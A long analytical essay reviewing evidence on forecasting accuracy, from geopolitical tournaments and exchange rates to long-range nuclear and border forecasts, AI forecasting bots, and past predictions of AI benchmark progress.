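Sport has clear rules, frequent games and immediate results, but its organisers try to keep it unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to make teams more equal, because a league would lose its audience if the favourite always won. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares prediction markets on sport with professional forecasters on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical. By its rough figures, the sports markets scored 0.04 better than someone who always says 50% (a skill score of about 16%), and the professionals scored 0.13 better (about 52%). The right odds on the easiest question about a league might be 90 to 10, while for many questions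 about world politics they are 99 to 1.

Social scientists have struggled to forecast societal change. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of researchers received historical data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for the following year. In the second, 120 teams took part after six months of new data had come in. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple rules (such as predicting the historical average, no change or a straight-line trend) or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the particular measure or used simpler models.

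Researchers have studied human forecasting skill most thoroughly in geopolitics. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%.

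The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers online, combined their forecasts, and then moved the combined probability further from 50%. Each year it identified the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters and grouped them into teams.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) collects the scores, which use Brier's original, doubled scale. On the second year's questions, giving every outcome equal odds would have scored 0.53. A forecaster in the middle of the field scored roughly 0.32, about 40% less error than equal odds, and the best scored 0.14, about 74% less. The best of thousands had some luck, but most of the superforecasters stayed at the top the following year.

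The control group is a better comparison, because its members answered the same questions and could follow the same news. Tetlock has said his project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently meaning that its Brier score was that much lower. The 78% figure is hard to reconcile with the score of about 0.13 that Kokotajlo reports for the project's combined forecasts. Together they imply that the control group scored about 0.6, which is worse than giving every outcome equal odds. The lead was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

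The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour-long course on probability, base rates and common biases. These volunteers were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years. Because assignment was random, self-selection cannot explain the result, so people can learn at least part of the skill of forecasting such questions.

| Domain | Baseline | Edge over the baseline | Typical forecast horizon |
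|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and precipitation | Operational model; linear regression | Better than the model, level with the regression | About a day |
| Exchange rates | No change | None that is consistent | 1 to 12 months |
| GDP growth | Statistical model of past growth | Some at short range | A quarter or two |
| Recessions | Rule using interest rates | None; the rule does better | A few quarters |
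| Returns on stocks and funds | Equal odds on five ranks | About 2% for the best of 163 teams | 4 weeks |
| Sport | Equal odds | About 16% for prediction markets | Days |
| Societal change | Average, no change or straight-line trend | None on average | 1 to 12 months |
| Geopolitics, 2011–2015 | Equal odds | About 40% for a middling forecaster, 74% for the best | 1 to 12 months |

The domains can't be ranked by how far forecasters beat the baseline, because the baselines differ too much in difficulty. Hardly anyone can beat equal odds when forecasting stock returns, but equal odds are easy to beat when forecasting world politics.

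### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up, or nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters on questions about current events. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. It compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier.

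The gap between professionals and bots narrowed again in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, far too close to zero to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Neither result proves that the bots and the professionals are equal. The spring interval includes a professional lead of almost five points, and the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. The score was close because the bots often won by larger margins.

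On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck matters more in a single Cup than in the repeated comparison with professionals.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions taken from forecasting platforms, and half from "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions earlier in 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8. A forecaster who gave every question equal odds would score 50,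 and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

By July several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the humans and AI systems having answered different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the AI systems were being compared with a human score that had not been updated in two years. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

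Some earlier claims of parity relied on asking AI systems about past events while trying to hide the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes how search results can reveal those outcomes anyway. Live questions at least avoid this problem, because the events haven't happened yet.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short forecast horizons. The spring tournament ran from January to April, and its questions resolved by the end of May. Topics included politics, economics, technology, health and sport. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mainly dataset questions and those with the shortest forecast horizons.

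AI systems are also weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A good score on current events is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can forecast 2040 or give sound advice on what a policy would change.

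### Exchange rates and geopolitics

Forecasters have shown a clear edge in geopolitics and hardly any on exchange rates. For exchange rates, they have decades of daily prices and can find out within hours whether they were right, while political crises are rare, unlike one another, and may take a year to resolve. Plentiful data and quick feedback are therefore not enough to make one domain easier to forecast than another.

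Competition among traders explains much of why exchange rates are hard to forecast. When traders learn that a currency is likely to rise, they buy it, and it rises at once. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (Engel and West, 2005) showed that even a correct economic theory may then be little help in forecasting. Today's rate depends on what traders expect interest rates, incomes and money supplies to be for years ahead. If those quantities drift without returning to a fixed level, and distant expectations count for nearly as much as current conditions, the rate moves almost entirely in response to surprises, so a forecast of no change is close to the best anyone can make.

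Competition among traders doesn't fully explain how currencies move. If it had removed all the easy profits, a currency with interest rates 3 percentage points higher than another's would be expected to fall against it by about 3% in a year. Otherwise, people could gain by borrowing in the low-rate currency and lending in the high-rate one. In practice, high-interest currencies have often failed to fall as expected. Economists disagree about how much of the resulting gain is a reward for risk and how much comes from traders' mistakes.

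The geopolitical tournament gave volunteers feedback that diplomats rarely get, since they answered many questions and found out how they had done. They also looked for similar cases when none were obvious. A forecaster who thinks a particular ceasefire is unique can still ask how often ceasefires last a year. Kokotajlo reports that, of the principles taught in the training, only the use of such comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. And a correct forecast seldom changed the pattern it relied on, since a ceasefire doesn't usually break down because volunteers expect it to hold.

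These results limit what we can conclude from Kahneman and Klein's view of politics. They thought long-term political forecasting was impossible, mainly because experts in an earlier study by Tetlock had done no better than newspaper readers. The Good Judgment Project doesn't directly contradict them, because its questions resolved within about a year. But even the earlier study is weak evidence for their conclusion. Simple trend extrapolations beat all the experts in it, so there were regularities that the experts failed to use. Kahneman and Klein accept elsewhere that formulas can beat chance in environments where people can't.

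The contrast between the two domains also comes partly from how researchers measured skill. They usually compare exchange-rate forecasts with a prediction of no change, and they often compare geopolitical forecasts with equal odds on each outcome. When one answer is more common than the other, a forecaster can beat equal odds by knowing only the base rate. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters did more than this, since they also beat the control group, but their skill scores against equal odds exaggerate how much more.

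"No change" is also a much stronger baseline when the latest value is a price. Today's exchange rate, for example, already reflects the combined opinion of everyone who trades the currency. A political question has a comparable baseline if people are betting on it, and ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price on each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared 527 forecasters with these prices. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. The system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came closest.

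So even strong forecasters have trouble beating market prices on current events, as they do with currencies. Some bettors make money, though, and a correction for 527 tests is strict enough that it could hide a small edge. The founder whose AI made almost $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were arriving. One of his co-founders expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If that happens, forecasts of politics will become more accurate, but any one forecaster will have less of an advantage.

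The conditions explain the social scientists' results less well. Nobody trades on next year's polarisation figures, the researchers had years of data, and the forecast horizon was about the same as in the Good Judgment Project. Lack of practice may be the reason, since few social scientists make and score forecasts. Selection is another possible reason, because superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, while the social scientists volunteered. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

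Economists have had few recessions to learn from, which would explain why they never developed an instinct for predicting them. It doesn't explain why they gave so little weight to interest rates after researchers had published the relationship between rates and recessions. Rudebusch and Williams call this a puzzle.

It is also circular to blame forecasters' failure in a domain on its lack of stable regularities if that failure is the main evidence for the lack. Shanteau's list is more useful because anyone can check in advance whether a task is repetitive, how soon feedback arrives, and whether it concerns things or behaviour. But by that list geopolitics should be a poor domain for forecasters, and intelligence analysts are among his examples of experts who do badly. Favourable conditions are a reason to look for skill in a new domain, but only scored forecasts can show whether forecasters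 have it.

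## How accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

Most of the skill described so far appeared in forecasts of about a year or less, but forecasts of AI progress often look five, ten or twenty years ahead. Long before he co-led the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and reported on them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy in this research "declined toward chance five years out". People who doubt long-range forecasts often overstate this finding by saying that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years.

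### What the 2005 study found

Each expert in Tetlock's study made forecasts about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question offered three possible futures. For example, the largest party in a parliament could lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term forecasts usually looked three to five. Muehlhauser's article for Open Philanthropy reproduces the scores:

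| Forecasters | Forecast horizon | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Short | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts | Long | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | Short | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts | Long | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Both scores use squared probabilities. A calibration error of 0.01 therefore means that stated probabilities were off from the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points. The experts were off by about 15 points in the short term and 16 in the long term. A discrimination score of 0.01 means that forecasts accounted for about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and giving every outcome the same probability would account for none. The experts' share fell from about 16% to 13%, so they lost only about a fifth of their discrimination at three to five years. Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop when he first heard the claim.

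The table also suggests that the experts had little advantage over the base rate to begin with, even one or two years ahead. A forecaster's advantage is the discrimination score minus the calibration error, and the two are nearly equal in all four rows. The experts knew something about which outcomes were more likely, but their miscalibration roughly cancelled the benefit.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that the study showed neither of two things others took from it: that experts are no better than chimps throwing darts, and that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. It had no data that bore directly on the second claim, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had resolved by 2005.

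### Questions that get easier with time

An unpublished report to IARPA plotted AUC for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters against the time left before each question closed. AUC measures how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. As Muehlhauser describes the chart for Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters were close to chance about 375 days before closing, while superforecasters were well above it and did about as well as they did at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right just before closing. Muehlhauser thinks the results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year, although the data end at about that point.

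The near-perfect scores just before closing are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. Suppose earthquakes strike a region at random, with a 0.2% chance each day, and a question asks whether one will strike in the next 365 days. A forecaster who knows only this rate starts at 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or 52%. If 335 days pass without an earthquake, only 30 remain, and she lowers her forecast to 6%. If an earthquake has already struck, she raises it to 100%.

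Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that an earthquake will strike a region within a given year. The chance is 50% at the start, and the daily risk is constant. If she updates her estimate as the year passes, her expected Brier score falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.03 with 30 days left. Over many such questions, her AUC rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Her scores improve only because she has seen what happened during most of the year. She is no better at predicting whether an earthquake will strike tomorrow than she was at the start.

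Any question about whether something will happen by a certain date can behave like this, including the tournament's question about a deadly incident in the South China Sea in 2013. Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping the period fixed and changing only how far ahead they ask about it, for example by asking in January, June and November whether an earthquake will strike in December. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters at 375 days is more informative than the slope of either curve, because both groups had the same time left. The slope may also reflect differences in difficulty between questions, since only those that stayed open for more than a year can contribute to the 375-day scores.

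### When forecasters choose the questions

On some platforms, long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists write and judge their own questions. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for questions, scores got worse as the horizon lengthened, but only from 0.151 to 0.169.

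The most likely explanation for the PredictionBook result is that people who can choose their questions pick easy ones when they look far ahead. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav's analysis of data from the same two websites, separates comparisons of forecasts on the same question from comparisons between questions. On any one question, later forecasts were generally more accurate. But forecasts on long-running questions were slightly more accurate overall, which hid the decline in accuracy at longer horizons when niplav pooled all the forecasts.

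Open Philanthropy's staff have a similar record with their predictions about grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found no clear relationship between accuracy and forecast horizon in 743 scored predictions. He suggests this may be because staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. The record isn't strong evidence, because staff usually scored their own predictions and their average Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Only 13% of all the predictions they had made were about events four or more years away.

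niplav also tried to calculate how far ahead accuracy would reach chance, by fitting curves to the data and extending them. The answers ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the curve, the website and the way of grouping the forecasts. Data like these cannot tell anyone how many years ahead foresight ends.

Rethink Priorities found that events happened less often than people on both websites predicted, and that the gap tended to widen at longer range. For PredictionBook forecasts more than five years ahead, the best-fitting correction would turn a 70% forecast into 49%. Rethink Priorities advises treating such corrections with caution, because they didn't make new long-range forecasts well calibrated. One possible cause of the bias is that most questions are about whether some specific thing will happen, and forecasters give too little weight to how rarely such things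 happen.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best direct evidence on long forecast horizons comes from a side project in Tetlock's research. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 states or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people nuclear questions and added 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede. The last forecasts resolved in 2022.

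Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change rarely and some of the risk factors are visible years ahead. They left out hopeless questions, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and tried to leave out trivial ones, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb.

They counted people as experts on nuclear proliferation if much of their career had involved nuclear weapons or strategy, or, in 1997, if they had also written on the subject. This gave four experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Nine people in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. The Brier scores were as follows:

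| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | No change | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rate here is a demanding baseline because it uses frequencies the researchers knew only afterwards. At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had about half less error than the base rate, and the generalists had about a fifth less. On average, the experts gave a 72% chance to the states that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the others. The generalists gave 52% and 13%.

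Experts on proliferation overestimated the risk less than generalists did. When experts put the chance of a declaration above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The researchers had suspected that experts would exaggerate the danger, since they benefit when others worry about proliferation.

Expertise made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders. Both groups' forecasts had about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years, but about an eighth less at 25. Both groups gave too little probability to change. Nine of the 40 questions resolved yes over the 25 years, including those on Sudan's break-up and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

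Brier scores rose with the horizon on both nuclear and border questions, but a higher score doesn't always mean less skill, because more events occur over 25 years and the questions get harder. The nuclear experts' score rose from 0.02 to 0.05 while the base rate's rose from 0.02 to 0.10, so the experts' advantage over the base rate grew. On border questions, both scores and skill got worse.

The samples are small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The measures of expertise were crude. The researchers also acknowledge that asking easy questions about a calm period of history made skill easier to find.

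The small number of independent events limits this evidence even more than the number of forecasters does. Every nuclear-status question whose correct answer was yes concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Because the researchers asked about most countries in both years and at three forecast horizons, these three cases produced ten yes answers among 126. The statistical test that found a clear advantage for experts treated all 126 as independent. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, so the experts' success depends largely on understanding South Asia and North Korea.

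Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts also did better on the hard cases alone, so their lead did not come only from easy cases like Sweden and Brazil, which anyone who read a good newspaper could probably rule out. The narrowest set of hard cases is a poor test because it contains only the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers, so anyone who gives high probabilities to everything will do well on it. The experts also kept their lead on the wider sets, which are more convincing because they add countries that made no such declaration, first Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya.

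The ranking could still have come out differently. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but the generalists would have scored better if someone had. With only one outcome, nobody can tell whether 5% or 13% was closer to the true risk.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves to 50 and 100 years. On the extended curves, the nuclear experts were still more accurate than a 50% guess after a century, while forecasters on borders were no better than one after about 50 years. These results are weak evidence about skill, because the curves are based on three forecast horizons and even someone who said that no border would ever change would have beaten a 50% guess at 25 years.

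### How small risks add up

Long-range forecasters often need to turn a risk over a short period into a risk over a long one. If an event has a probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The chance that an event happens at least once over a period is 1 minus the chance that it never happens. Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.99. The chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war in the century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

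If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives an event 20% within 5 years should give it 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. People's answers differed from this rule by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most of those who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the rule.

The average forecasts of nuclear war show the same difference. The experts' 5% for ten years compounds to 40% for a century, which is what they forecast. The generalists' 13% compounds to 75%, but they forecast 42%. Although the two groups disagreed strongly about the next decade, their forecasts for the century are almost the same, so a better record over the first decades doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

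Part of the generalists' shortfall may come from averaging people who disagreed, rather than from poor reasoning. Suppose one person thinks the risk of war is 2% a year and another thinks it is zero. Their average for the first year is 1%, which the formula turns into 63.4% over a century. But the first person should say 87% for the century and the second should say zero, which averages 43%. The same holds for one person who is unsure which of the two rates is right. Applying the formula to an uncertain best guess of the yearly risk therefore overstates the long-run risk.

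Compounding also magnifies small disagreements about annual risk. A risk of 0.5% a year becomes 39% over a century, while 2% a year becomes 87%. Forecasters could not learn within a few years which estimate is right, because the event would probably not happen in either case.

### Forecasts of technology

Old forecasts of technology over ten to thirty years should be the closest comparison for AI, but the studies of them are hard to use. Muehlhauser found several retrospective assessments, including Fye et al. (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and concluded that all had many of the faults he lists, such as missing probabilities and baselines. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, which aimed to collect at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser picked the source documents for it and preferred careful, well-informed ones, so even a perfect evaluation would not have described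 technology forecasts in general.

Mullins's study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy give examples of the odd results. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. The study counted the forecast as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed margin. A 1975 forecast described which antennas would make up deep-space communication stations in 1985. The study gave it an error of 13 years because the description was already true in 1972.

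Muehlhauser is unconvinced by the chance baselines in Mullins's study and in the one by Fye and colleagues. Mullins's baseline was the success rate of random forecasts about when something would happen, but many of the real forecasts were not about timing. One said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another that the world's population would be below seven billion that year. Mullins gave many such forecasts an error of zero years, then compared the success rate of all the real forecasts with that of random dates.

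Even when a forecast gives a date, it is hard to work out how often it would be right by chance. A forecast made in 1980 might say that a device will first appear in 2000, and be counted as correct if the device appears within six years either way. A date drawn at random from 1981 to 2020 has a 33% chance of falling within that margin, but the chance drops to 13% if the range extends to 2080. A forecaster who is right 25% of the time would therefore do better than chance with the longer range and worse with the shorter one, and the forecast gives no basis for choosing between them. As a result, we can't tell from the studies how far ahead people forecast technology better than chance.

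### Why accuracy declines at different rates

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *k* days, it reaches the size of the system's normal variation, *L*, after *k* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days, and the forecast is then worthless. If errors double every two days and the first measurements are wrong by 1% of the normal variation, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend it by only about a week. Once the forecast has become worthless, meteorologists can still give the average weather for the season, but knowing today's weather no longer helps.

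Forecasts of slow-moving variables lose accuracy much more gradually. If a border has a 1% chance of changing each year, it has a 78% chance of staying where it is for 25 years, so a forecaster who predicts no change will usually be right. Identifying the exceptions takes skill. Tetlock and colleagues compare this to structural engineering. Engineers can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but they can judge the risk from the slope, the soil and the foundations.

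Experts had an edge in forecasting nuclear weapons but none in forecasting borders. Both change slowly, so slow change alone doesn't explain the difference. Tetlock and colleagues think it may lie in how well people understand the causes. A state that wants a bomb has to master nuclear engineering, which rests on well-defined scientific principles, while political science explains less about why borders change. They suggest that answering four questions might reproduce much of the experts' judgement: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies could reassure it, and whether pressure or incentives could make it stop. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

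Some systems also tend to return towards their earlier state after a disturbance, so errors stop growing and forecasts can stay useful for a long time. In others, a disturbance grows, as a war can when it draws in more countries, and a small mistake about the starting conditions becomes a large mistake about the outcome. Sceptics of long-range forecasting think most of world politics is of this second kind, or at least that nobody can tell in advance which kind they are facing. Tetlock and colleagues' results on nuclear weapons count against the strongest version of this view, though only for one subject in one period.

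Calendar time is a poor measure of how hard a forecast is. Prieto argues that the difficulty of predicting the result of a research grant depends on how many steps have to go right and how complex they are. If a project starts a year late, the forecast horizon grows by a year but the result is no harder to predict. In AI, much more can change in a year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a five-year forecast spans fifteen doublings, whereas most of the disputed borders in Tetlock's study did not change once in 25 years. His results suggest that some forecasts can beat a baseline over decades, but they don't support trusting a five-year forecast of AI as much as one of borders.

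## How forecasters have done on AI progress

AI changes so fast that people can already score many predictions from a few years ago. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then tried to change each other's minds. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

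### The 2022 tournament

Three of the resolved questions asked how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

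| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters expected even slower progress. It is harder to tell whether they did worse than chance, because forecasters gave a distribution of possible scores for each benchmark and the institute's article does not state which scores counted as the outcome. If the possible scores were divided into five ranges, equal odds would give each a 20% probability. The experts would then have given the outcome a higher probability than equal odds on all three benchmarks, while the superforecasters would have matched equal odds on QuALITY and fallen below them on MATH and MMLU. With ten ranges,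 the superforecasters would have been well above equal odds on QuALITY and slightly below them on MATH. Their 7.2% on MMLU would exceed equal odds only if there were at least 14 ranges.

The percentages could also be the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one, in which case equal odds are the wrong comparison. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and four independent results would all be 20.1% or lower only about once in 600 times. These four results were far from independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. The percentages support the claim that forecasters expected progress to be too slow, but without the ranges they can't show that forecasters did worse than chance.

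The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups tied partly because superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So superforecasters expected slower technical progress than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than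 experts on AI but more accurate on climate. This makes the AI results weaker evidence that the experts understood AI better, because people who expect most technologies to advance quickly would also have done relatively well on AI.

Most participants did worse than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continued trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. These comparisons pool all the subjects, and a rule that works well for nuclear arsenals may work badly for AI benchmarks.

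The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. Specialists had estimated higher risks than superforecasters, especially for AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The accuracy scores have not settled the dispute, since their correlations with beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy may have little to do with beliefs about long-term risk, but 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, are also a rough measure of accuracy.

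### Benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind of the best AI benchmark scores on 30 June of each of the next four years. These are among the earliest AI benchmark forecasts to have been scored. Forecasters expected 12.7% on the MATH benchmark in the first year, and the result was 50.3%. The record was about 7% before a single language model, Minerva, produced most of the rise.

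Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the second year went better. He had by then published his own forecasts, which were slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of about 72.5% when the result was 86.4%.

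*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. This claim is too broad, because his evidence about experts in the first year came from informal conversations, and some experts did well in the second year. He suspects that they did better because they wrote down numbers and had a small amount of money at stake. Experts who register forecasts may also be better informed than those who only chat about the subject.

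Steinhardt also found that many of the tournament's superforecasters had apparently not heard of Minerva, which had just scored 50% on MATH. Their first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance to scores above 55%. Experts may have looked better simply because they had heard of Minerva. Superforecasters raised their estimates a great deal in the final round, but Steinhardt still ranked them behind the experts. His ranking was provisional because he used newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the unknown 2024 scores, but the institute's later results point the same way.

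The accuracy of a benchmark forecast can depend on the question's detailed rules. The highest MATH score that counted in 2023 was 69.6%. The same research had produced a method that added about ten points, but it broke a rule about training data. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%, but that would not have counted either because the question excluded calculators. A forecast of 76% was therefore too high under the rules as written, though it would have been about right under looser ones.

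Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress on the MATH benchmark but still beat chance. On the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median was 76.3%, and the result fell just below the middle half of its distribution. The community earned a Baseline score of 7.1, on a scale where giving every outcome equal odds scores zero. Its forecasts were also too high on a question from elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, which covered the harder part of QuALITY. The community expected 80.6 by January 2025, and the result was 69.7. Forecasters in the tournament had been too pessimistic about QuALITY, so whether forecasts for a benchmark are too high or too low can depend on who makes them and how the question defines the score.

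The community's forecasts on two other Metaculus questions look almost perfect. For *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (MMLU), the median was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%. For *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (romeodean, 2024), about a test of graduate-level science, the community forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. But GPT-4 had set the MMLU record months before the deadline, and the GPQA question stayed open until the end of December 2024, after OpenAI had announced its o3 model. People who answered late may have looked up the score. To measure foresight, an evaluator would need the medians from an early date fixed in advance.

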